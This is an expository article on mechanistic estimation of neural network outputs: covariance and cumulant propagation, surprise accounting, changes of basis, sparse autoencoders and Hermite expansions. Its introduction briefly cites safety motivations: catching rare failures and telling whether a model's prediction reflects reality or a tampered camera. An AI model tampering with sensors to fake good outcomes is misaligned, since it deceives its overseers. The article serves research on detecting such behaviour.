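# Choosing a basis for tracked covariances in neural networks: neurons, rotations and learned features

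## What does it mean to explain a network by tracking covariances?

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a fixed non-linear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation, and each entry belongs to one neuron. To find out how a network behaves on average, people normally run it on thousands of sampled inputs and take the mean of the outputs. One can also try to calculate the average from the weights and a description of the inputs, without running the network. The result is called a mechanistic estimate.

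Exact calculation is infeasible for most networks of interest because their intermediate quantities depend on one another in too many ways. A mechanistic estimate therefore treats quantities as independent by default and tracks only the correlations that matter. The list of those correlations is a kind of explanation, since it records where the network's parts are not independent. The coordinates used to describe the activations determine how long the list must be, and whether correlations between pairs of quantities are enough or triples and quadruples are also needed.

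Most of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley, and is motivated by AI safety. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) hoped that such estimates would expose failures too rare to show up in testing. They also hoped to learn whether a model predicts a smiling face on camera because someone will be smiling or because someone will have tampered with the camera (the problem of eliciting "latent knowledge"). ARC's *Research update* describes a related hope of flagging inputs on which a model does well by a different mechanism from its usual one. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned that application into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

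### Presuming independence

A toy problem from the Alignment Research Center shows the style of reasoning. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any of the roots are computed, the best guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in all. The sixth decimal digit of the root of 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5 but doesn't change the guesses for the other nineteen digits. Someone extrapolating from that one sample would instead estimate 100. The digit for 102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90.

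Christiano and colleagues call this kind of procedure a heuristic estimator. It takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on those arguments. When two quantities X and Y are multiplied and no argument links them, the default, called the presumption of independence, is E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E is the average.

Number theorists often reason this way, presuming that events are independent until they find a reason to think otherwise. The reliability of their estimates depends on how well they search for such reasons. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. The two events are slightly related, since x + 2 is odd whenever x is, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.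 Presuming independence for x and x + 1 also gives N/(ln N)², but that estimate is far too high because one of the two numbers is always even.

### One covariance on a small circuit

An arithmetic circuit is a chain of additions and multiplications, which makes it a convenient stand-in for a network. Here is an example from Christiano and colleagues. The inputs z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The circuit computes

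a = z₁ + z₂,  b = 1 + z₂,  output = ab.

The crudest estimator is mean propagation, which passes only averages from gate to gate. It gives E[a] = 0 and E[b] = 1, and so it puts the average output at 0 × 1 = 0. The right answer is 1. The trouble is that a and b both contain z₂, so they tend to be large together. For any two quantities,

E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a,b),

where the covariance Cov(a,b) measures how far they rise and fall together. In this circuit Cov(a,b) is just the variance of z₂, which is 1, and the corrected estimate is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. One can check it by multiplying out: the product contains the term z₂², whose average is 1, and every other term averages to 0.

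Covariance propagation does this systematically. It keeps a mean for every node of the circuit and a covariance for every pair of nodes. Additions are easy, and the formula above gives the exact mean of a product if its inputs are right. What the means and covariances do not settle is how a product ab covaries with some third quantity c, since that depends on all three at once. Christiano and colleagues fill the gap by treating a, b and c as jointly Gaussian, which gives

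Cov(ab, c) ≈ E[a]Cov(b,c) + E[b]Cov(a,c).

They choose the Gaussian because, among all distributions with given means and covariances, it has the highest entropy and so adds the least further structure.

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes how the same recipe works on an actual network. A layer's linear step, x → Ax + b, changes the mean from μ to exactly Aμ + b and the covariance matrix from Σ to exactly AΣAᵀ. If a neuron's value before the ReLU is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its mean afterwards is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The covariance between two neurons after a ReLU has no such closed form and needs numerical integration. The method then treats the new activations as Gaussian and moves on to the next layer. This approximation is the source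 of the error, because a ReLU's output is never negative and so cannot be Gaussian.

Even so, the method can do things that sampling cannot. Wu's example is a neuron that computes ReLU(z − 10) for a standard Gaussian z, which is non-zero less than once in 10²³ inputs. Sampling would in practice produce only zeros and could not distinguish this neuron from a dead one, while the formula gives its tiny positive mean directly.

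### Cumulants, for when pairs are not enough

Variables can depend on each other even when all the covariances between them are zero. Let X and Y be two independent fair coin flips, each scored +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three are independent, so their covariance is zero. But the product XYZ is always 1, whereas its average would be 0 under the presumption of independence.

Joint cumulants, written κ, extend the covariance to dependences of this sort. The defining rule is the partition formula, given here as in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Split the variables into non-overlapping groups in every possible way. For each way, multiply together the cumulants of the groups. The sum of all these products is the average of the variables' product:

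E[X₁X₂⋯Xₖ] = Σ (over partitions π of {1,…,k}) Π (over groups S in π) κ(Xᵢ : i in S).

For one, two and three variables this reads

E[X] = κ(X)

E[XY] = κ(X,Y) + κ(X)κ(Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X,Y,Z) + κ(X,Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y,Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

The first-order cumulant is the mean and the second-order cumulant is the covariance. The third-order cumulant is what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting the contributions of the means and covariances. In the coin example those contributions are zero, so κ(X,Y,Z) = 1. A joint cumulant is zero if its variables split into two groups that are independent of each other, so a non-zero cross-cumulant (a cumulant of different quantities) means those quantities are not all independent.

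All cumulants of a Gaussian above order 2 are zero. Cumulants can equivalently be defined, up to factorials, as the coefficients in the power series of log E[exp(t₁X₁ + … + tₙXₙ)]. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, this logarithm equals t·μ + ½tᵀΣt, which has no terms of degree three or more. So when estimating E[XYZ], treating X, Y and Z as jointly Gaussian gives the same result as setting their third-order cumulants to zero.

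This suggests an obvious generalisation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022 as cumulant propagation. One decides which cumulants to track, either all of them up to some order or a chosen list. One then goes through the circuit gate by gate and computes each tracked cumulant from earlier ones, putting in zero wherever an untracked one appears. Additions never raise the order. Multiplications do, because

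Cov(ab, c) = κ(a,b,c) + E[a]Cov(b,c) + E[b]Cov(a,c),

so a second-order fact about the product depends on a third-order fact about its inputs. In a deep circuit exact bookkeeping soon gets out of hand, and one has to cut it off somewhere.

The case for the method in 2022 was mostly informal. Christiano and colleagues wrote that tracking higher cumulants kept improving their estimates, but they reported no experiments. The evidence is firmer now, at least for wide networks with random weights, where a refined version by Wu and colleagues beats sampling.

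### Why its inventors thought it inadequate

Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties they wanted heuristic estimators to have. For instance, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. Cumulant propagation has every property on their list except respect for proofs. It sometimes estimates a negative average for a square, even though squares are provably never negative.

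Their simplest example needs only covariances. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, with Cov(X,Y) = Cov(Y,Z) = 0.9, and suppose nobody has tracked Cov(X,Z). Then

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X,Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X,Z),

and putting in zero for the missing covariance gives −1.2. For anyone who hopes to prune a big covariance matrix down to a short list, this is an awkward result. Zero looks like the neutral guess, but it is an impossible one here: the two covariances of 0.9 already force the third to be at least 0.62. The highest-entropy guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a sensible 0.42.

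With covariances, one can fix this problem by tracking every pair or by filling the gaps with the highest-entropy solution, and both take a manageable amount of time. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general fix for higher-order cumulants that avoids an exponential slowdown. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, its third and fifth cumulants are zero, and the sixth is untracked. The partition formula gives E[X⁴] = 103 and, with zero for the missing cumulant, E[X⁶] = 1,515. The estimated average of (100X − X³)² is then 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085, which is impossible because a square cannot be negative. (Christiano and colleagues print −8,485, having used 100 for the fourth moment.) Rounding negative estimates up to zero does not help much, since it discards all the information that went into them, and a simple version of it also means that the estimate of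 a sum may no longer equal the sum of the estimates.

Every estimator has a milder problem, which is that learning a true fact can make its estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the best guess for their sum is 0. If A is 1 while B and C are both −1, learning A moves the guess to 1, further from the true sum of −1. Tracking more terms usually helps, but someone who picks the facts to mislead can make the estimate much worse.

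### The list as an explanation, and its price

In sparse covariance propagation, the explanation is a list of pairs of nodes. The estimator computes covariances for those pairs and sets the rest to zero. For the small circuit above, the list needs the variance of z₂, the covariance of z₂ with b, and finally the covariance of a with b. These three entries trace the answer to its cause, which is that z₂ reaches the output by two routes. A sampled average would also have come out near 1, but it doesn't reveal the cause, because it would have come out the same even if someone had scrambled the circuit beyond recognition.

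A list that names every pair is also an explanation of sorts, just a bad one. Checking every possible input is likewise a valid proof that a circuit always outputs TRUE, and nobody learns much from it. So length has to count against an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* offers a simple rule for this:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

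Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin flip. The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs TRUE every time. Without any explanation, the output on each of the 256 possible inputs could equally have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 0 bits of explanation plus 256 bits of surprise. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, since it might have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, and the total falls to about 107.25 bits.

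The circuit has two halves that meet at this last gate, and their NOT gates follow a matching pattern. Stating the pattern takes 15 more bits. It implies a correlation of −0.125 between the two halves, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125 and brings the total to 107.17 bits. The total barely falls, because the 15 bits of explanation reduce the surprise by only slightly more than 15 bits. The other gates also follow a pattern, in which wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Stating this takes 7 bits, and the two patterns together imply that one half is the exact negation of the other. The correlation is then −1, the output has to be TRUE, and the total is 23 bits of explanation plus 0 bits of surprise.

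The size of an explanation is easy to count for gates, because each fact is a yes-or-no matter. Covariances are real numbers, and for them size has at least three reasonable definitions. The simplest is the number of values stored, one for each tracked covariance or higher cumulant. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 covariances between different neurons and about 166 million third-order cumulants among three different ones, so the count depends heavily on the order of the correlations tracked. However, it counts a negligible correlation the same as a strong one.

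Measuring the information gained avoids that. The information gained is the average of log₂(p/q) over actual activations, where p is the distribution that includes the tracked correlations and q is the distribution that treats everything as independent. For two Gaussian quantities with correlation ρ, it equals −½log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. In the small circuit, a and b have covariance 1 and variances 2 and 1, so their correlation is 1/√2 and tracking their covariance gains exactly half a bit. With a correlation of 0.1, the gain would be less than a hundredth of a bit.

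Neither measure counts the complexity of the estimator itself, so an explanation can be short because the estimator contains much of the detail. Suppose an estimator has a single switch that makes it track either no covariances or all of them. The explanation "on" is one bit long, even though the estimator then tracks half a million covariances. Counting computation avoids this problem, because each tracked covariance adds terms to later sums whether or not the explanation lists it. There is no accepted rule for converting between these measures, and a set of coordinates that scores low on one may not score low on another.

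Tracking every correlation in a trained network would take too much computation. Training can make particular high-order correlations important, and according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, an estimator would then probably need "advice", meaning extra information about which of them to track. The advice could be short if better coordinates left only a few important correlations, all of low order.

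### One activation in three kinds of coordinates

If a layer has two neurons, and their values on some input are 3 and 4, then its activation in the neuron basis is (3, 4). The network applies its non-linear function in this basis, one neuron at a time.

A rotation describes the same point along new perpendicular axes. With axes along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) has coordinates (4.8, 1.4). Its length is still 5, and rotating back recovers the original coordinates, so no information is lost.

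A dictionary can have more directions than the layer has neurons. Suppose it contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 5 times the last direction, so one can write it as the strengths (0, 0, 5). But it is also 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or (3, 4, 0), so one needs a rule for choosing between the descriptions. Such dictionaries are used anyway because many researchers suspect that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions would have to overlap, but they would rarely interfere because few features are active at once.

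The usual tool for finding such a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on a large sample of activations. (The Alignment Research Center mentions SAEs as a rough model for where the adjustable parts of an explanation might sit.) For an activation x with n entries, the encoder computes m strengths, called latents, with m usually several times n:

f = ReLU(Wx + c).

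The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = Df + d,

where the m columns of D are the dictionary directions, each of length 1. A feature is one such direction together with its latent. Training adjusts W, c, D and d to make the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

small on average. The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction. The sum of the latents pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets how hard. In the example, both (0, 0, 5) and (3, 4, 0) rebuild the activation perfectly, but their strengths add up to 5 and 7, so the penalty favours the description with a single active feature. Fixing the length of the directions matters here, because otherwise training could shrink the latents for free by stretching the directions.

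Unlike a rotation, an SAE usually reconstructs activations only approximately, leaving an error x − x̂ that its features don't capture. The dictionary also contains m × n numbers, which should count toward the size of any explanation that uses it.

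## What does a change of coordinates alter, and what does it leave alone?

A rotation is one kind of linear change of coordinates. In any linear change, y = Ax, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, with the weights in a matrix A. If A is invertible, the change loses no information, because x = A⁻¹y. No linear change can turn a network full of third- and fourth-order correlations into one that needs only covariances, although some can eliminate most of the entries in the table of cumulants at a given order.

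### How cumulants transform

Covariances already show the pattern. If y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then multiplying out gives

Cov(y₁, y₂) = 2Var(x₁) − Cov(x₁, x₂) − Var(x₂).

The new covariance is a weighted sum of old variances and covariances. No means enter it, and no third-order cumulants. The same holds at every order. At order 3 the rule is

κ(yₚ, yᵣ, yₛ) = Σ (over i, j, l) Aₚᵢ Aᵣⱼ Aₛₗ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₗ),

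and at order k each term has k weights in place of three. McCullagh's *Tensor Methods in Statistics* (1987) is the standard text on how arrays of cumulants behave under such changes.

The proof is short if one uses the definition of cumulants as coefficients (up to factorials) of the power series of log E[exp(t·x)]. For the new coordinates,

log E[exp(t·Ax)] = log E[exp((Aᵀt)·x)],

so one gets the new series from the old one by putting Aᵀt in place of t. Each entry of Aᵀt is a weighted sum of the t's, with no constants and no squares. A term of degree 3 in the old series therefore becomes a sum of terms of degree 3 in the new one, and the same goes for every other degree. Adding a fixed vector b to y adds only t·b to the logarithm, which changes the means and nothing else. The rules for passing a mean and a covariance matrix through a layer's weights are the cases k = 1 and k = 2.

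So the orders never mix. If all third-order cumulants of x are zero, then all those of y are zero too. When A is invertible, the converse also holds, because applying the inverse restores the original table. An invertible A therefore can't turn a non-zero third-order table into one that is all zeros. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, recall a classical theorem that the Gaussian is the only distribution whose cumulants all vanish beyond some order. Any other distribution has non-zero cumulants at arbitrarily high orders, in every set of linear coordinates.

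Within one order, though, a linear change can alter the entries of the table a great deal. Diagonal entries, such as κ(y₁, y₁, y₁), describe the shape of a single coordinate's distribution, while cross-cumulants, such as κ(y₁, y₂, y₂), describe how different coordinates are correlated. The coordinates are independent exactly when every table from order 2 upwards is diagonal, another standard result that Mesters and Zwiernik use. There are then no correlations to track, even though the high-order diagonal entries remain.

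A rotation preserves the sum of the squares of all entries in the cumulant table at each order, just as it preserves the length of a vector. It can change how much of that sum comes from the diagonal and how much from the cross-cumulants.

### Two switches, seen from the wrong angle

Suppose two independent switches s₁ and s₂ are each on (value 1) with probability 0.1 and otherwise off (value 0). Now describe them along axes turned by 45 degrees:

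x = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,  y = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

(Strictly, this also flips the direction of one axis, which makes no difference here.) There are only four possible states.

| s₁, s₂ | Probability | x | y | xy² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.354 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | 0.707 | −0.707 | 0.354 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 1.414 | 0 | 0 |

The covariance of x and y is (Var(s₁) − Var(s₂))/2, which is zero because s₁ and s₂ both have variance 0.09. But x and y are far from independent, since knowing x fixes y up to its sign. Someone who checked only covariances would miss this and conclude that there was nothing to track.

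The dependence shows up at order 3. A single switch with probability p has third cumulant p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which for p = 0.1 is 0.072. The switches are independent, so their third-order table contains this number twice on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The transformation law then gives

κ(x, y, y) = (0.072 + 0.072)/(2√2) ≈ 0.051.

Ignoring this number makes the estimated average of xy² much too small. The mean of x is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141, and the mean of y² is 0.09. If x and y were independent, the average of xy² would be 0.141 × 0.09 ≈ 0.013. The true value, from the table, is 0.18 × 0.354 ≈ 0.064, about five times as large. The difference equals the missing cross-cumulant.

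In the switch coordinates the presumption of independence gives the right answer. There

xy² = (s₁³ − s₁²s₂ − s₁s₂² + s₂³)/(2√2).

A switch is 0 or 1, so all its powers equal the switch itself and have mean 0.1. With independent switches, each mixed term has mean 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the average is (0.1 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.1)/(2√2) ≈ 0.064. An estimate that assumes independence therefore depends on the starting coordinates.

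In the switch coordinates, all the third-order weight is on the diagonal, but the rotation spreads some of it to off-diagonal entries. In the turned coordinates, κ(x, x, x) and κ(x, y, y) are both about 0.051, while κ(x, x, y) and κ(y, y, y) are zero. The full table lists κ(x, y, y) three times, once for each ordering of its arguments, so cross-cumulants make up three quarters of the squared total.

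Covariances give no help in finding the way back, because with equal variances they are zero at every angle. Third-order cumulants do help. Mesters and Zwiernik prove that if a table of order 3 or more is diagonal, with at most one zero on the diagonal, then the only rotations or reflections that keep it diagonal are those that reorder the axes or flip their signs. Any other angle would give the two switches third-order cross-cumulants. (How to search for a good rotation in a real network is a separate problem.)

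### Keeping everything up to order K

An estimator that keeps every cumulant up to some order K and sets the rest to zero can use any invertible linear coordinates without changing its answer. The transformation law converts its tables exactly, order by order, and a table of zeros stays zero. The tables therefore describe the activations in the same way in either system, and the same calculation on that description gives the same answer.

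The switches make a good test because changing coordinates did not by itself improve the estimate there, even though it may look as if it did. The following estimates are all of E[xy²], whose true value is about 0.0636.

| Cumulants kept | Numbers stored | Estimate using x and y | Estimate using s₁ and s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to order 2 | 5 | 0.0127 | 0.0127 |
| Diagonal entries only, up to order 3 | 6 | 0.0127 | 0.0636 |
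| All up to order 3 | 9 | 0.0636 | 0.0636 |

When we store everything up to order 2, the switch coordinates do no better than the others. The Gaussian approximation gives 0.028 for the average of s₁³ instead of the correct 0.1, and the final estimate is wrong by the same amount as before. When we store everything up to order 3, both coordinate systems give the exact answer. Only the middle row depends on the coordinates. The switch coordinates give the exact answer from six stored numbers instead of nine, because the discarded entries are zero in those coordinates.

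The saving is small with two coordinates and enormous with many. Cumulants don't depend on the order of their arguments, so the number of distinct order-k cumulants in n dimensions is the number of ways to pick k items from n with repeats allowed:

C(n + k − 1, k).

Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments on networks of width 256, with K from 1 to 4. At that width there are 32,896 distinct second-order cumulants, 2,829,056 third-order and 183,181,376 fourth-order, including entries that repeat a neuron, such as variances. Only 256 entries at each order are on the diagonal.

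Changing coordinates is therefore wasted effort for an estimator that keeps the complete tables. Converting an order-k table takes k multiplications by A, about as much work as passing the table through another layer's weights. The estimator then has to convert the table back to the neuron basis before the next activation function.

It also follows that some errors do not depend on the choice of linear coordinates. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an example with a single hidden number, which is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The network outputs α if the number exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the true output is always 0. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance, both 1, exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so the estimated average output is about 0.023α, and the error grows without limit as α increases. With only one hidden number, there are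 no other axes to rotate to, and rescaling or shifting the number does not change the error.

Similarly, a change of basis can't fix the negative averages that cumulant propagation sometimes gives for squares. When K is 3 or more, a table of cumulants cut off at order K usually belongs to no distribution, because only a Gaussian has cumulants that are all zero above some order. All invertible linear coordinates describe the same cut-off table, so changing between them can't make it belong to a distribution.

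In practice, Wu and colleagues' algorithm depends partly on the choice of coordinates. At each activation function, it computes cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, such as variances, more accurately than those whose neurons are all different. This distinction exists only in the neuron basis. When they removed this treatment and one other refinement together, the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider. The other refinement, used when K is odd, keeps one extra number from the next order up. When K = 1, this number is the sum of all the variances, which is the same along any set of perpendicular axes.

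### Keeping only part of the table

The estimate is no longer invariant to a change of coordinates when the estimator drops some entries of a given order and keeps others. Each entry in the new coordinates is a weighted sum of entries in the old ones, including those the estimator set to zero. Dropping the off-diagonal entries in one coordinate system is therefore a different approximation from dropping them in another.

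Gaussian fits to a layer's activations are the simplest example of this. A full-covariance fit keeps the means and the whole covariance matrix, so it is complete tracking with K = 2. A diagonal fit keeps only the means and variances and treats the coordinates as independent, which can fail badly. In an example from Kuang and Lin, a network copies one standard Gaussian input into m hidden neurons and outputs their average. The copies are identical, so the output equals the input and has variance 1. The diagonal fit treats them as m independent quantities, each of variance 1, so it gives the average a variance of 1/m, which is too small by a factor of m.

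The same diagonal rule gives the correct variance if the first axis points in the direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√m and the others are perpendicular to it. Because the copies are equal, the coordinate along the first axis has variance m and every other coordinate is always zero. The output is the first coordinate divided by √m, so its variance is m/m = 1. The estimator stores no more variances than before. A full-covariance fit gives 1 in both coordinate systems.

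Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, attribute the use of diagonal fits in earlier work to the lack of an exact formula for covariances after an activation function. They give one as an infinite series in the correlation between the two neurons. Kuang and Lin have since found a closed form for ReLU and several other functions, using two-variable Gaussian probabilities. The failure with copied neurons also occurs outside toy networks. Kuang and Lin saw diagonal fits understate the spread of the output in many of their test networks, including a wide one with trained weights.

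Replacing the Gaussian with a more flexible shape does not remove the dependence on axes. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Rotated Mean-Field Variational Inference and Iterative Gaussianization*, look for the closest distribution with independent coordinates, where each coordinate may have any smooth shape. The result depends on the rotation they apply first, and after one rotation it still has independent coordinates along a single set of axes. They prove, under mild smoothness conditions, that if such a fit is no better than a standard Gaussian in almost every rotation, the target is itself a standard Gaussian. For every other target, some rotation therefore allows a better fit than a standard Gaussian, but this does not show that one rotation is enough.

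A rotation can always make the covariance table diagonal, but usually no rotation can remove all the cross-cumulants at higher orders, because there are far too many of them. In 256 dimensions a rotation has 32,640 adjustable angles, exactly as many as there are covariances between different coordinates. At order 3 there are about 2.8 million cross-cumulants to remove, and even a general invertible matrix has only 65,536 entries to adjust. *Efficient Orthogonal Tensor Decomposition, with an Application to Latent Variable Model Learning* (Király, 2013) shows that, among general tables of numbers with three or more indices, those that can be written as a sum of single-direction terms with perpendicular directions form a set of measure zero. A table picked at random from a continuous distribution will therefore almost surely not be one of them.

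A trained network's table is not random. Finding a better linear basis depends on the network having a special structure, like the switches, that a rotation can expose.

### Two ways past the linear limit

A non-linear change of coordinates can sometimes make variables independent when no invertible linear change can. Take the earlier example of two coin flips, X and Y, and their product Z, which have zero covariances but a third-order cumulant of 1. After any invertible linear change, all three new coordinates would still vary, so independence would require at least 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of values, and the triple has only four. But if we replace Z with W = XYZ, which is always 1, then X, Y and W are independent and have no correlations of any order. We can still recover Z as XYW.

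This works for many distributions besides coin flips. Chen and Liu alternate rotations with non-linear functions that act on one coordinate at a time. Earlier work on density estimation had shown that suitable sequences of these steps bring a distribution arbitrarily close to a standard Gaussian, which has no cross-cumulants. However, the description of the data must then include the whole sequence, which may be long.

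The other way out is to use more features than dimensions. Suppose three independent switches share a plane, and each one adds its own direction to the activation when it is on: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The eight possible activations are all different, and their outline is a hexagon. If some pair of linear coordinates were independent, every value of one would occur with every value of the other, and the outline would be a parallelogram. So no linear coordinates in the plane are independent, whereas the three switches are. (The formula for the cumulants of such a sum belongs with the discussion of learned features.)

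Extra directions don't help if they are read off linearly. The transformation law also holds for non-square matrices, as Király shows, so measuring an activation along 2,048 directions instead of 256 only gives weighted sums of the cumulants one already had. It also increases the number of distinct entries at order 2 from 32,896 to 2,098,176. In the plane example, recovering the three switches from two coordinates takes a non-linear rule that identifies which of the eight points has occurred.

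A sparse autoencoder has more latents than dimensions and computes them with a ReLU. If every latent were positive on every input, the ReLU would do nothing, and the latents' cumulants would follow the linear law. The encoder can therefore do more than a linear change only through latents that the ReLU sets to zero on some inputs but not others.

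## When is it enough to track correlations between neurons?

Estimators usually keep their tables of means, covariances and higher cumulants in the neuron basis, because the activation function acts there, one neuron at a time. Each neuron's average output therefore depends only on the distribution along its own axis. Rotated coordinates lose this convenience. If u and v are the coordinates along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the first coordinate after the activation function is

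0.8 ReLU(0.8u − 0.6v) + 0.6 ReLU(0.6u + 0.8v),

and its average depends on how u and v vary together. With 256 neurons, it would generally depend on all 256 rotated coordinates at once.

Tracking low-order correlations between neurons works very well in wide, shallow networks with random weights. It works less well as networks get deeper, and training undermines the reason it works.

### One layer, step by step

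Wu and colleagues study networks with n neurons in every layer and no bias terms. They draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are n independent standard Gaussians. Their algorithm estimates the average output of one particular network from its weights, so general facts about random networks are not enough. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which have means of zero, variances of one, and zeros for every other cumulant.

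Multiplying by the weights is the easy step, since each table of cumulants transforms exactly. All of the approximation happens at the activation function, here called g. Cumulants behave well under sums and products, but a ReLU is neither, so the algorithm rewrites it as a series of polynomials. The ones it uses are the Hermite polynomials:

He₀(x) = 1,  He₁(x) = x,  He₂(x) = x² − 1,  He₃(x) = x³ − 3x, …

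When x is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. For a neuron whose value z has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expansion is

g(z) = Σ (over k ≥ 0) (1/k!) cₖ σᵏ Heₖ((z − μ)/σ),

where cₖ is the average of g(z)Heₖ((z − μ)/σ), divided by σᵏ, with z treated as Gaussian. Every neuron gets its own expansion, because the means and variances differ. The first two coefficients have simple meanings: c₀ is the average output and c₁ is the average slope. For a ReLU with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the slope is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so c₁ = 0.5. The other early coefficients are c₀ = c₂ ≈ 0.399 and c₃ = 0.

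The covariance of two outputs now follows quickly. If x and y are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the average of Heₖ(x)Heₗ(y) is zero unless k = l, in which case it is k!ρᵏ. Multiplying the two expansions together therefore leaves a single sum, the series found by Wright, Nakahira and Moura:

Cov(g(zᵢ), g(zⱼ)) = Σ (over k ≥ 1) (1/k!) cₖ(i) cₖ(j) Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)ᵏ.

For two ReLU neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, it begins

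0.25ρ + 0.0796ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴ + …

Wu and colleagues extend this to activations that are not Gaussian. Their general formula has one term for every allowed way of grouping the factors zᵢ, zⱼ and so on, and each term multiplies Hermite coefficients by cumulants of the incoming values. The groups must link all the neurons involved. Groups of one never occur, and a group of two must join different neurons, because the Hermite polynomials already account for each neuron's mean and variance. For example, a neuron's third cumulant adds c₃κ(z, z, z)/6 to its estimated average output. The covariance of neurons i and j gains the term c₂(i)c₁(j)κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ)/2 and the same term with i and j swapped.

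In practice one has to cut these sums off, and whether that is safe depends on how large the cumulants are.

### Why repeated neurons need special treatment

In the first layer, the covariance of two neurons is the sum over inputs of the products of their weights. A neuron's variance is therefore a sum of n squared weights that average 2/n each, or about 2. For two different neurons, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the covariance has a typical size of 2/√n. At width 256 that is 0.125, and dividing by the variance gives a typical correlation of 1/16.

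At ρ = 1/16, the first term of the series gives 0.01563 and the full sum is 0.01594, so stopping after one term underestimates the covariance by about 2%, and by less in a wider network. For a neuron's covariance with itself, ρ is 1. The first term then gives 0.25, which is 27% below the true variance of 0.341, and widening the network doesn't reduce this error.

The same trouble affects every cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. Wu and colleagues get round it with what they call power cumulants. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two neurons and the algorithm needs κ(h₁, h₁, h₂). The square h₁² is itself a function of z₁ alone, so one can expand g² in Hermite polynomials just as one expands g. This gives κ(h₁², h₂), which involves two different neurons and has a rapidly shrinking series. The desired cumulant is then

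κ(h₁, h₁, h₂) = κ(h₁², h₂) − 2E[h₁]κ(h₁, h₂).

Covariance propagation, the order-2 case (K = 2), computes the variance of each output exactly for a Gaussian input. The variance is E[g(z)²] − E[g(z)]², and both averages are one-dimensional integrals with closed forms for a ReLU. For the covariance between two different neurons, the method uses only the first term of the series.

### What a random layer passes on

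For odd K, the algorithm also keeps one number, the full trace of the table at order K + 1. This is the sum of the cumulants whose arguments come in matching pairs. For K = 1 it is the sum of the variances, and for K = 3 it is Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(hᵢ, hᵢ, hⱼ, hⱼ).

A single number can do so much because the next layer's weights are random. A neuron with incoming weights w₁, …, wₙ has variance

Σᵢ wᵢ² Var(hᵢ) + Σ (over i ≠ j) wᵢwⱼ Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ).

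The terms in the second sum have random signs and mostly cancel. In the first sum, each squared weight averages 2/n, so the total is about 2/n times the sum of the variances, whichever neurons contribute most to it. Similarly, the fourth cumulant of the new neuron, averaged over the random weights, is 3(2/n)² times the full trace at order 4.

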